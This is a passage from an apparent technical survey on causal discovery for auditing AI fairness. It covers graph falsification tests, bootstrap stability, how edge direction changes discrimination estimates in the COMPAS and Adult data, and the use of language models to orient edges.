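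Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, apply the idea to lists of claims about pairs of variables, which might come from experts or language models. If the claims give linear effect sizes and agree on an order of the variables, they can never strictly contradict each other. For example, the claims might be that A raises B by 0.5, B raises C by 0.4, and A lowers C by 0.9 overall. A direct effect of −1.1 from A to C reconciles all three, and hidden common causes can account for any remaining correlation.

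Jahn and Janzing combine separate causal claims into one model and ask how plausible it is. They assume the combined model should need less hidden confounding than the separate claims do, because it includes more of the common causes. They asked several language models about five national statistics, including income, schooling and child mortality. Some of the language models scored no better than random numbers.

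### Is the graph better than a shuffled one?

An auditor may also start with a finished graph, perhaps from an expert, and test the independences it implies. Some of these tests will fail even if the graph is right, so the auditor needs to know how many failures are too many. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2025) tested three accepted graphs at the 5% level and found failure rates of 8% for the proteins, 22% for a network of cloud services and 50% for the car data.

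One proposed check compares the graph with shuffled versions of itself, which keep its shape but assign the variables to random positions. If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs fail as few tests as the original, the original is no better than chance and is considered falsified. All three accepted graphs passed this check. The car graph failed 50% of its tests, but only about 3% of its shuffled versions did as well.

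The comparison works only if the graph implies a distinctive pattern of independences. A chain of three variables can be arranged in six ways, two of which keep the original variable in the middle. A third of the shuffled graphs are therefore Markov equivalent to the original, so the chain could not beat 95% of them even with perfect data. Eulig and colleagues report this fraction as a separate measure of whether a graph is falsifiable. If marital status, working hours and approval are all directly linked to one another in the lender's graph, the fraction is 100%.

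A graph can pass this test and still be far from the accepted graph. On the protein data, about 55% of shuffled versions did at least as well as the NOTEARS graph, which failed, compared with about 4% for the LiNGAM graph, which passed. But turning LiNGAM's graph into the accepted one took slightly more edits than the accepted graph has edges, so an empty graph would have been a little closer. Eulig and colleagues also warn that a discovery algorithm may already have used some of the same independences to build its graph. Only tests that the algorithm did not run, and whose results do not follow from the tests it did run, can count as evidence for the graph.

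The shuffling method gives a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the graph is no better than random, but not for the hypothesis that the graph is true. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) point out in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* that self-compatibility, coherency scores and redundant tests do not directly provide a valid statistical test of either hypothesis.

### Edges that recur

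Analysts who bootstrap a discovered graph rerun the algorithm on resamples of the data, each with as many rows as the original, drawn with replacement. They usually report the percentage of resamples in which each edge appears. According to *Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024), this percentage estimates how likely the algorithm is to return the edge, not how likely the edge is to be real.

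Resampling protects against chance errors. In *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025) ran BOSS and a fast version of GES on 100 resamples of each simulated dataset and kept the edges that appeared in at least half of them. For sparse graphs of 20 variables and datasets of only 100 records, more than 80% of the edges BOSS returned with resampling were real. A single run needed about 1,000 records to do as well.

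The percentages depend on how the analyst resamples. Bootstrap samples contain repeated rows, so n rows carry about as much information as n/2 independent ones. An algorithm that treats them as n independent rows tends to add too many edges. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' settings, the average gap between an edge's percentage and the share of edges with that percentage that were real stayed at 7 to 8 points, even with 10,240 records. Drawing 90% of the rows without repeats kept the gap below 2 points. These figures cover whether two variables are linked, not the direction of the arrow, and the simulations had no hidden common causes.

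Hidden common causes can make a false edge extremely stable across bootstrap resamples, because every resample lacks the same variable. In the earlier example with an unrecorded skill, PC kept a false edge between group and score. Their correlation was 0.2, and their partial correlation given the record was −0.24. With a sample of 1,000, PC would detect both correlations in nearly every resample, so the false edge would appear close to 100% of the time. *Obtaining Accurate Probabilistic Causal Inference by Post-Processing Calibration* (2017) notes that bootstrap percentages may be miscalibrated even with unlimited resamples, and proposes correcting them with a sample of relationships whose true status is known, which an auditor will rarely have.

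Percentages for single edges also don't show which edges occur together, as *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) points out. Suppose a third of the resamples order three linked variables as A, B, C, a third as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. The arrows A → B, B → C and C → A each appear in two-thirds of the graphs, but no graph contains the loop they form together.

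### Equivalent graphs get the same result

Checks based on independences cannot distinguish between graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, because these graphs imply the same independences and so have the same coherency score. In the hypothetical lender's case, marriage affects approval in the chain but not in the fork, yet both graphs would do equally well on every independence test. Resampling does not help orient the edges that differ between equivalent graphs, because PC leaves those edges undirected whenever its tests are right. LiNGAM can choose between equivalent graphs by making an assumption about noise, but it may make the same wrong choice on every subset of the data.

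A change in the system can help distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences, such as A → B and B → A. Orchard and colleagues use a single extreme event, such as a fault in a cloud service. Suppose engineers know that the fault began in A, and B then takes a value so extreme that it normally occurs once in a million readings. If the graph were B → A, the fault could not have affected B, and B's value would be a one-in-a-million coincidence. This is strong evidence against B → A, but it requires knowing that something disturbed A, which ordinary records do not show.

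### What to disclose

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that the field has no shared standards for comparing or even discussing its assumptions. They call on researchers to state when each assumption applies and how it can fail. Researchers can find some of the relevant facts before running an algorithm. Jonnalagedda and colleagues give a diagnostic for each problem they found in company records, such as events too rare for their effects to be detectable.

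For a reader to judge a discovered graph, its authors should disclose at least:

- how the records entered the dataset, how many there are, and which relevant variables are missing;
- the algorithm, the independence test or score, the significance level or penalty, and any other settings they tried;
- which assumptions are doubtful for this system, including whether a developer has adjusted the model to equalise outcomes;
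- which arrows they fixed in advance, for example from the order of events, and which came from the data;
- the complete CPDAG or PAG, with its undirected edges, conflicts and ambiguous triples, and the rule they used if they resolved any of these;
- the result of every check, including failures, and whether it reused tests that had produced the graph;
- how they resampled the data, if they report percentages for edges.

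## How far does the verdict of an AI audit depend on the discovered graph?

Two auditors with identical records can disagree about whether a model discriminates if their causal graphs differ in the direction of a single arrow. How much that difference matters depends on which measure of discrimination they use, since each relies on a different part of the graph.

### What each measure takes from the graph

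Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a religious group. The capital is home to 80% of members and 20% of non-members. The lender's model bases its decisions only on where applicants live. It approves 70% of applicants in the capital and 20% elsewhere, so it approves 60% of members and 30% of non-members.

The total effect of membership (A) on approval (Y) is the overall change if someone set membership from outside:

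$$\text{TE} = P(Y=1 \mid do(A=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(A=0))$$

If religion influences where people live, the graph is membership → residence → approval, and the total effect is the whole gap of 0.30. If living in the capital makes people more likely to join, the graph is membership ← residence → approval. Changing anyone's membership would then leave the approval rate at 45%, so the total effect is 0. Both graphs fit the same records, as in the earlier example with marital status and working hours.

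Auditors often divide the total effect into a direct and an indirect part. Let $C_a$ be where a person would live with membership a, and $Y_{a,c}$ the decision they would get with membership a and residence c. The natural direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = P(Y_{1,C_0}=1) - P(Y_{0,C_0}=1), \qquad \text{NIE} = P(Y_{0,C_1}=1) - P(Y_{0,C_0}=1)$$

The direct effect measures what happens when membership changes but people still live where they would have lived as non-members. The indirect effect measures what happens when only where they live changes. In the example, the direct effect is 0 in both graphs, because the model gives members and non-members in the same place the same output. The indirect effect is 0.30 in the first graph and 0 in the second.

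Reversing the arrow can also change a direct effect. Suppose a different model approves members 10 points more often than non-members in the capital, but 6 points less often elsewhere. If residence is a mediator, the direct effect weights these gaps by where non-members live, 20% in the capital and 80% elsewhere, which gives 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 points. If residence is a confounder, the weights come from the whole population, half of which lives in the capital, and the effect is +2 points. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) gives one formula for both graphs, with whole-population weights. For a mediator, this formula matches the paper's own definition only in special cases, such as when the gap is the same in every place.

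Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a model would have made the same prediction for each person if their protected attribute had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority's model predicts fraud from income, and income is 0.5 + 0.2 × local + noise, where "local" is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his noise term is 0.2. Keeping this noise and changing his nationality gives an income of 0.7. The model is fair to Bob if it makes the same prediction at 0.7 as at 0.9. If the graph had no arrow from nationality to income, his income would stay at 0.9, and any model that used only income would pass.

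Even a correct graph is not enough to determine this measure. Suppose religion does affect where people live, and we want to know what share of the non-members outside the capital would live there if they were members. If everyone has some degree of attachment to the capital, and membership lowers the degree needed to live there, the share is 75%. If instead 80% of people would live in the capital only as members and the other 20% only as non-members, the share is 100%. Both accounts imply the same records and the same results for any experiment that sets membership. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that the equations behind such accounts are generally untestable, even with experiments on every variable.

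| Measure | What an auditor must take from the graph |
|---|---|
| Total effect | Which variables confound the protected attribute and the decision |
| Direct effect | Whether an arrow links the two, and which variables are mediators or confounders |
| Indirect effect | Which variables the attribute affects on the way to the decision |
| Counterfactual fairness | Every variable the attribute affects, together with the equations |

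### One reversed edge in the COMPAS records

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, for a 2016 investigation. Binkytė and colleagues ran several discovery algorithms on five variables from these records: race, sex, age, prior offences, and whether the person committed a violent crime in the next two years. They fixed part of the order of the variables in advance, with race, sex and age first, then prior offences, then reoffending.

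The algorithms disagreed about direct discrimination. PC and FCI drew an arrow from race to reoffending, but GES did not, and neither did SBCN, a method designed for fairness assessments. According to an appendix to *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, SBCN considers an arrow wherever an earlier event raises the probability of a later one, then uses a score to select among these arrows. Confounding can also raise this probability, so SBCN's arrows do not have the usual causal meaning.

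Binkytė and colleagues counted an effect of race through age or sex alone as indirect discrimination. They treated any effect through prior offences as explained and therefore legitimate. No algorithm can make this judgement. An auditor who thought that unequal policing had inflated some defendants' records would classify prior offences differently and could reach a different verdict from the same graph.

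PC and GES left edges between race and the other two personal characteristics undirected, so Binkytė and colleagues tried each direction that created no new collider. The table shows the indirect discrimination they computed. Positive values mean discrimination against non-white defendants.

| Algorithm | Edge between race and age | Edge between race and sex | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
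| PC | race → age | race → sex | 0.096 |
| PC | age → race | race → sex | −0.064 |
| PC | race → age | sex → race | −0.018 |
| GES | race → age | race → sex | 0.084 |
| GES | age → race | race → sex | 0 |
| FCI | age → race | sex → race | 0 |

Reversing the edge between race and age in PC's graph changes the verdict from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour. The total effect varies less and is positive in every graph, ranging from 0.050 in FCI's graph to 0.125 in the graphs where race affects both age and sex.

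Read literally, none of these orientations makes sense, because a person's race cannot change their age or sex, or be changed by them. The records cover only people who entered the criminal justice system, so selection may have created the associations. PC and GES cannot represent such selection. In FCI's output, an arrowhead pointing from age to race can mean that race does not affect age and that something unmeasured links them.

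If race affects neither age nor sex, an auditor would probably want to compare people of the same age and sex. FCI's graph leads to this comparison, which gives 0.050. The larger total effect of 0.125 and the change of sign in indirect discrimination both depend on arrows that an auditor could have ruled out before looking at the data. The dispute over the direct arrow is harder to resolve because an auditor can't reject either answer on common-sense grounds.

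### An effect on whom, and of what?

The outcome in this study was recorded reoffending, so even a correct estimate of race's effect on it would not show that COMPAS discriminates. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, by Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, proposes estimating the total effect of a protected attribute twice, once on past human decisions and once on an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm replicates the existing disparity if the two effects are equal, amplifies it if the second effect is larger in the same direction, and reverses it if the signs differ. This comparison corresponds to a legal "but-for" question of whether the outcome would have been different without the algorithm.

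Their simulated example also shows how much the answer depends on the graph. In the simulation, employers hire 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, a gap of −8.4 points. Liberals are more often poor, and poverty lowers the chance of being hired. Treating socioeconomic status as a confounder gives a total effect of +2.7 points, so being liberal helps slightly overall. The direct effect is −11.7 points, but liberals also do more community service, which adds 13.5 points.

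If an auditor thought that political affiliation affected socioeconomic status, instead of the reverse, the resulting graph would be Markov equivalent to the original, because status has no causes in the original and affiliation has no cause other than status. Affiliation would then have no confounders, and its total effect would be the raw gap of −8.4 points. The human decisions would appear to disadvantage liberals, and an algorithm that had seemed to reverse the past pattern might seem to replicate it.

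### Sex and income in the Adult dataset

Binkytė and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records. They used 32,561 records to study how sex affects the chance of earning more than $50,000, treating age and marital status as illegitimate mediators and education as a legitimate one. PC, FCI and GES all left the edge between sex and age undirected. Positive values in the table indicate discrimination against women.

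| Effect and algorithm | age → sex | sex → age |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, GES | 0.157 | 0.196 |
| Indirect discrimination, PC and FCI | −0.003 | 0.184 |
| Explained by education, GES | 0 | −0.027 |

Both columns again depend on an arrow from sex to age, which is impossible. To explain the change from −0.003 to 0.184, Binkytė and colleagues suggest that young married women earn less because of motherhood, while older ones have more time for their careers. This could explain why the income gap varies with age, but it doesn't support the claim that sex affects age.

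The choice of algorithm mattered too. The effect explained by education reached 0.132 in the PC and FCI graphs but was zero or slightly negative with GES. Only SBCN produced a direct arrow from sex to income. Every estimated total effect was positive, indicating that women were at a disadvantage overall, but the algorithms differed on how it arose.

Another study of the Adult dataset seems to show that even ordinary fairness metrics depend on the direction of the graph's arrows. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used GES, which left the edge between gender and occupation undirected. They fitted equations to two equivalent graphs, generated artificial data from each and trained logistic regression models. They then removed features and measured the change in the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. With gender → occupation, removing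 hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15, although removing some other features narrowed it. Every removal narrowed the gap when the graph had occupation → gender instead.

Equivalent graphs can generate the same distributions, and this metric depends only on the distribution, so the difference must come from the fitted equations or from chance. Monjezi and colleagues used linear models, which may fit better in one direction than the other. Their result gives reason for caution about artificial data generated from a discovered graph, but it doesn't show that the direction of the arrow affects error rates in the real records.

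### Reporting a range

When an edge is undirected, an auditor can compute the effect for every graph in the equivalence class and report the range. For the religious group, the total effect would be between 0 and 0.30. This range is a fair summary of what the records can support, provided that the equivalence class is right. On COMPAS, an auditor who ran only PC and reported its full range would have left out 0.050, because no graph in PC's class gives a value that low.

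Zuo and colleagues developed a related method for training a counterfactually fair model. Any model that uses only variables the protected attribute doesn't affect is counterfactually fair. Their algorithm sorts variables by whether the attribute affects them in all, only some, or none of the equivalent graphs. A cautious developer uses only the variables in the last group.

If the protected attribute A has no causes in the graph, all its edges must point outwards, and the uncertain group is empty. Suppose A → B and the edge B – C is undirected. If A and C are not linked, Meek's first rule gives B → C, so A affects C. If they are linked, the arrow A → C already makes C an effect of A. Repeating this argument along longer paths shows that A affects every variable it could possibly affect. The directions of some other edges may remain unknown, but they don't change which variables A affects.

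Assuming that race or sex has no causes can lead to a bad graph, even though the assumption seems harmless. On COMPAS, PC left the edges race – age and race – sex undirected. Adding only the assumption that race has no causes turns them into race → age and race → sex, the orientation with the highest total effect and the most indirect discrimination. An auditor could instead forbid any link among the three variables. But the graph would then imply that race is independent of age and sex, so adjusting for them should not change the total effect. In these records, adjusting for them lowers the estimate from 0.125 to 0.050.

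Zuo and colleagues tried their method on the grades of 395 students, assuming that sex has no causes. In the graph they discovered, sex affected study time, going out and two measures of alcohol consumption, so they left these out of the fair model. Its typical prediction error was 3.51 grade points, compared with 3.48 for a model that left out only sex. The model that left out only sex had an average counterfactual unfairness of 0.25, and the fair model had none. But they computed the counterfactuals from the same discovered graph, so the fair model was bound to score zero whether or not the graph was right.

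### Looking only for the direct arrow

An auditor who wants to know about direct discrimination doesn't need the whole graph. Maasch, Gan and colleagues, in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, introduce an algorithm called LD3 that looks only for the direct causes of the decision. LD3 works in three stages:

1. It sets aside variables that are unrelated to the decision or related to it only through the protected attribute. It also identifies other possible causes of the decision that are independent of the attribute.
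2. It tests whether each remaining variable is still related to the decision given the attribute, those other causes and all the other remaining variables. Variables that pass are direct causes.
3. It tests whether the attribute and the decision are dependent given the direct causes linked to both. If they are, it reports direct discrimination.

The number of tests LD3 runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. LD3 allows hidden variables elsewhere in the graph, but its guarantee requires that the data include every direct cause of the decision and none of its effects. With categorical data, LD3's second stage may also have little statistical power, because it conditions on many variables at once.

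LD3 also returns a set of variables to adjust for when estimating the direct effect. Maasch and colleagues use a controlled direct effect, which holds the mediators at fixed values for everyone. They average this effect over those values, but warn that an average of zero does not rule out discrimination, because effects at different mediator values may cancel out.

They applied LD3 to the COMPAS records of 6,150 black and white defendants, this time with the COMPAS score itself as the outcome. LD3, PC and another local method, LDECC, all found a direct arrow from race to the score at three significance levels. Only LD3 also identified juvenile offences as a direct cause of the score, consistent with the developer's documentation.

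ProPublica reported that race is not one of the COMPAS questions. If so, the arrow from race must stand for something missing from the data, such as answers to other questions that are associated with race. The data would then fail the requirement that every direct cause is measured. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved variables might account for some of the effect. An auditor can still conclude that the recorded history doesn't explain the whole gap, but the result is not evidence that the score uses race itself.

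When the outcome was actual reoffending, LD3 found no significant direct effect of race (p-values from 0.68 to 0.87). The results of PC and LDECC varied from strongly significant to p-values above 0.4. In Binkytė and colleagues' study, which used fewer variables and only violent offences, PC had drawn an arrow from race to reoffending.

Maasch and colleagues also examined about 44,000 records of US patients waiting for liver transplants. LD3 found a direct arrow from sex to receiving a liver in every setting, and PC and LDECC gave broadly similar results. PC's graph also included weight → sex, height → sex and education → height. Such arrows would badly distort an estimate of a total or indirect effect, but they need not affect whether sex and the decision share an edge. LD3 avoids drawing them, but as a result it can't distinguish confounders from mediators, so it can't show whether the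 lender's 30-point gap is an effect of religion.

### Averaging over many graphs

Valério and colleagues try to include uncertainty about the graph in the verdict. Their procedure, CF-GU, runs BOSS on bootstrap resamples and lists every DAG in each resulting equivalence class. It fits equations to each DAG, computes each person's counterfactual features and runs the audited model on them. It then reports the share of people whose prediction changes, with an interval across all the graphs. The main measure is the positive switch rate, the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one with a different protected attribute.

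They first tested it on 1,000 simulated people, each with a binary protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The audited model used only the features. The table gives the positive switch rate for logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1.

| What the auditor assumes | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
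| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

A came first in this simulation, so the second row is the best guide. The third row has an even narrower interval, around a value near zero. A false assumption can therefore make the audit wrong and also make it look more certain.

The average in the first row has no useful interpretation because CF-GU gives every equivalent DAG the same weight. The average therefore depends on how many DAGs happen to have each direction, and that count is not evidence about which direction is right. CF-GU collected 327 DAGs from 100 resamples, or 109 when A had to come first. These totals are consistent with 91 resamples that gave a chain with A at one end, which has three equivalent DAGs, and nine that linked every pair of variables, which gives six. A affects a feature in only one of the three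 chains, which explains why the average is about a third of 0.579.

On COMPAS, Valério and colleagues placed race, age and sex first and forbade links among them. They trained three models to predict reoffending without using race. They then changed defendants' race from white to black and counted how many predictions changed from "will not reoffend" to "will reoffend":

| Model | Share that changed | 95% interval |
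|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 41.7% to 42.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.8% to 28.8% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 24.5% to 29.1% |

The second interval has zero width, even though BOSS returned 29 equivalence classes. The graphs must have differed mainly in ways that did not matter for this model.

On the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records, the procedure found no clear discrimination without background knowledge. When sex, age, race and native country were required to come first in the causal order, it found discrimination against women with high confidence. The graphs became less certain, however, as the measure of disagreement between them rose from 0.50 to 0.67. The confident verdict therefore came from the assumed order. Valério and colleagues report 29 different equivalence classes from only ten resamples, which can give at most ten, so at least one of these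 counts must be wrong.

These intervals cover disagreement among graphs that BOSS returns from resamples of one dataset. They leave out several larger sources of uncertainty:

- **Hidden causes and selection.** CF-GU assumes there are none. If race comes first and nothing hidden is at work, any association between race and a criminal record that age and sex don't explain must be an effect of race.
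- **The equations.** The COMPAS and Adult audits use linear equations throughout, so the intervals don't allow for a different form.
- **The algorithm.** Every graph comes from BOSS with the same score and penalty. On COMPAS, PC and GES disagreed about a direct arrow.
- **The background assumptions.** Each interval takes them as certain.

An interval of 28.8% to 28.8% therefore reflects how little the graphs varied, given all these assumptions. Good background knowledge can still help. *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Cohausz et al., 2025) reports that including background knowledge naturally available in fairness problems made learned graphs more accurate and improved the fairness assessments based on them.

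### Graphs of a model's own behaviour

*Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also applies causal discovery to records of how models perform, to study why making a model fairer often makes it worse in other ways. The researchers trained neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and German credit data while applying 12 fairness methods to varying degrees. They then used DiBS, a score-based algorithm, to learn graphs of 46 variables, including accuracy, several fairness metrics and resistance to attacks.

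The researchers learned six graphs, one for each combination of dataset and protected attribute. The graphs had 138 arrows on average, but only 14 arrows appeared in all six. Even two graphs from the same dataset shared only 30% to 50% of their arrows. The explanations varied with the graphs. The researchers attributed the trade-off between accuracy and equal acceptance rates to two training metrics in the analysis for sex on COMPAS, and to two different metrics in the analysis for age on the German data.

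Six doctoral students reviewed parts of each graph and rejected between 2% and 10% of the arrows. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that the graphs are highly accurate. But the students saw the algorithm's answer before giving their own, so their agreement seems like weak evidence of accuracy when the graphs overlap so little. Ji and colleagues argue that the true relationships may differ between datasets. If so, a developer can't assume that an explanation from one dataset applies to another.

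The study has an advantage over the audits of loan or court records because the researchers chose how much of each fairness method to apply, so the effects of the methods on the metrics come from real interventions. Arrows between metrics lack this support. Accuracy and the F1 score, for example, summarize the same predictions, and nobody can set one of them directly, so it is hard to say what an arrow from one metric to another predicts.

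Other work uses a discovered graph to explain individual predictions. In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) ran FCI on data about 891 Titanic passengers. They turned the graph into a network of features that support or oppose each outcome, then looked for consistent sets of features. One set explains death by male sex, third class and a low fare, and another explains survival by female sex, first class and a higher fare. Both sets include being under six and a half years old, so that feature doesn't help explain the difference in outcome.

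The method learns its graph from who actually survived, not from any model's predictions. It would therefore produce the same graph for two models that relied on completely different features. Salgado and colleagues found that the features in their explanations matched those ranked highest by a decision tree and by SHAP, a common measure of feature importance. This agreement shows that the features are good predictors, but not that the graph's arrows are correct. Salgado and colleagues describe the explanations as plausible hypotheses, not confirmed causal accounts.

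Researchers can draw similar inferences from benchmark scores about what language models can do. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three underlying factors explained much of the variation: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Factor analysis assumes that unmeasured factors account for the correlations between tasks, so it doesn't test whether those factors cause the scores. It also can't show that improving one capability would improve another. A model's size and training data may affect all three factors, and models from the same developer are not independent observations.

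### Can anyone set race or sex?

One objection to all causal measures of discrimination is that nobody can set a person's race or sex. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin are associated with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". On this view, neither an expression like do(race = white) nor an arrow out of race has a clear meaning.

An auditor can change what a decision-maker sees, for example by sending an employer the same application under a different name or changing the sex recorded in a model's input. This gives a direct effect of sex or race on the decision a clear meaning. It helps less with a total effect, because changing a field on a form doesn't change the schooling or neighbourhood that came with a person's race. An auditor who reports a total effect has to say what hypothetical change it refers to, such as being born into a different family or being treated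 differently throughout life, because these changes could have different effects.

Defining a variable precisely can also settle the direction of some arrows. Monjezi and colleagues think both directions between gender and occupation can be valid, since occupation may shape how society perceives gender. But if the variable is sex recorded at birth, a later occupation can't affect it.

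## What can settle the arrows that observation leaves open?

An auditor whose graph has undirected edges can ask an expert on the system, ask a language model, or run an experiment. The expert and the language model can supply only an assumption about an edge's direction. An experiment supplies new data, and the expected results differ depending on the edge's direction. But an auditor can experiment freely only on the AI system, not on the society that produced the records it uses.

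### Background knowledge

Analysts usually give an algorithm background knowledge as lists of required and forbidden edges. Time order is a convenient source of forbidden edges. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) describes sorting the variables into tiers, such as childhood and adulthood, and forbidding every arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. This rule determines the direction of every edge between tiers. It doesn't add or remove edges, and it doesn't directly orient edges within a tier.

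One known direction may fix several others. Suppose PC returns A – B – C – D. The equivalence class contains four graphs, because any of the four variables could be the starting point from which all the arrows lead away. If we learn that A → B, only A can be the starting point, and Meek's first rule gives B → C and C → D. Learning that C → D is less useful, because it rules out only D as the starting point and leaves A – B and B – C undirected.

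*Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) gives a larger example, whose variables include children's screen time, sleep and well-being. The independences direct only two of its seven edges. Time tiers direct two more, and Meek's rules then direct another two. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) points out that time order can be more informative than one would initially expect, because the edges it directs can determine the direction of others.

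For the hypothetical lender, dates would help only if the auditor used them to redefine the variables. Some people marry before they start full-time work and others afterwards, so "married" and "works full time" have no single order. If the auditor replaced them with "married at 25" and "works full time at 30", the second couldn't cause the first, though a hidden common cause could still explain the association between them.

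A false constraint can orient other edges just as a true one can. If the true graph is A → B → C → D and an expert wrongly specifies D → C, Meek's first rule orients the other two edges backwards as well. Observational data can't expose the mistake, because the reversed chain is Markov equivalent to the true one. According to *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (2023), constraints that reverse the true order raise the structural Hamming distance more than other wrong constraints do.

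Wrongly forbidding an edge can also create false ones. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) gives an example in which one variable is a common cause of three others, and an expert wrongly rules out all three edges. PC conditions only on current neighbours, so it never conditions on the common cause and links all three effects to one another, even with perfect tests and unlimited data. With ten effects, the same mistake would delete ten true edges and produce 45 false ones.

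Some methods try to limit the harm from bad advice. A soft constraint adds a bonus to the score of graphs that agree with the expert, and strong evidence in the data can outweigh that bonus. *From Guess2Graph* proposes using the expert's guesses only to order the algorithm's tests. Neither approach helps much with an edge that the data leave open. Equivalent graphs have equal scores before the bonus is added, so even a tiny bonus decides the edge's direction. Reordering correct tests doesn't direct the edge.

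The harm from false background knowledge also depends on the algorithm. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) gave several algorithms the same false knowledge along with perfect test results, and their graphs still differed in how badly they predicted the effects of interventions.

### Asking a language model

Experts are scarce, but language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what causes what. A model can guess from the variable names alone that smoking causes cancer. PC and LiNGAM use the joint distribution instead, so a language model could in principle settle the direction of an edge that they cannot.

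Language models are better at proposing true causal links than at leaving out false ones. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*, asked GPT-4o about each pair of variables in Asia, a small medical network with eight arrows. It found all eight, but more than half of the arrows it returned were wrong. GPT-4o is an older model, and a tendency to propose false links matters less if an algorithm has already determined which edges exist.

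Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, tested this division of labour on 26 published networks. They simulated 10,000-row datasets from each network and ran PC and two score-based algorithms on them. They also asked three inexpensive language models for a graph, a total of 18 times per network. They then averaged the algorithms' results with the language models', giving each source equal weight.

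| | Algorithms | Language models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True edges found | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Found edges with the right direction | 77% | 96% | – |
| Average F1 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The combined graph beat the better of its two sources in 22 of the 26 networks. The gain came mainly from more accurate edge directions. The algorithms had favoured the wrong direction or been unsure for 312 true edges, and combining the sources corrected 210 of them. A minority of the false edges the models proposed were true edges reversed. In 31% of the false edges, one variable affected the other only indirectly, and in 30% the two shared a common cause.

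The 96% figure is probably too optimistic for an audit. The structures of all 26 networks came from experts or literature reviews, and Kitson and Constantinou simulated the data from them. A model that learned the published opinion on a subject would therefore be right by design of the test. In a real audit, published opinion could be wrong or not apply to this lender's customers.

The models may also have recognised the networks. To make that harder, Kitson and Constantinou replaced the variable names, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel". But another language model wrote the new names and descriptions after seeing each network's full definition and the paper it came from, so they could have contained clues to the answers. In a later check, the gain was no larger for networks that were easier to recognise or whose descriptions revealed more. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison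 would miss a leak that helped about equally in every network.

### Sensitivity to the model and the prompt

The choice of language model can matter more than the choice of method. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with six models. One method gives the model a table of correlations and asks for the whole graph. On a network with 46 arrows, its SHD was 13 with the best model and 562 with the worst. A graph with no edges would score 46. Larger models were not always better. Another method had an SHD of 100 with Qwen3-8B and 459 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

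A language model's causal judgments also depend on how the question is worded. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that these judgments change with word order, irrelevant details, and how far apart the text mentions the two variables. They also show that researchers can inflate a method's score by putting part of the true answer in the prompt, which they think helps explain the consistently favourable results in the literature.

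Peng and colleagues' own method, CauTion, tries to measure how far to trust a language model before using it. It runs PC, GES and a third algorithm, and accepts their result for every pair of variables on which all three agree. On the largest network, with 76 variables, they agreed on 96.6% of pairs, and 99.6% of those results were correct. CauTion then tests the language model on 30 of the agreed pairs and uses the score to weight the model's answers on the disputed ones. It asks about each direction twice, swapping the order of the variables, and ignores the model if the answers conflict.

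CauTion had an SHD of 28 on the largest network, compared with 40 for GES alone, and its results varied little between language models. The weighting assumes that a model is as reliable on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Agreed pairs may well be easier, in which case CauTion would give the model too much weight.

An auditor with a finished CPDAG would probably prefer the simpler approach of asking a model about only the undirected edges. In the same experiments, a method that did this with PC's output barely helped. Compared with PC alone, its SHD was one lower on three networks, the same on two, and five higher on one. The method passes each answer to Meek's rules before asking the next question, so one wrong answer can direct several edges wrongly.

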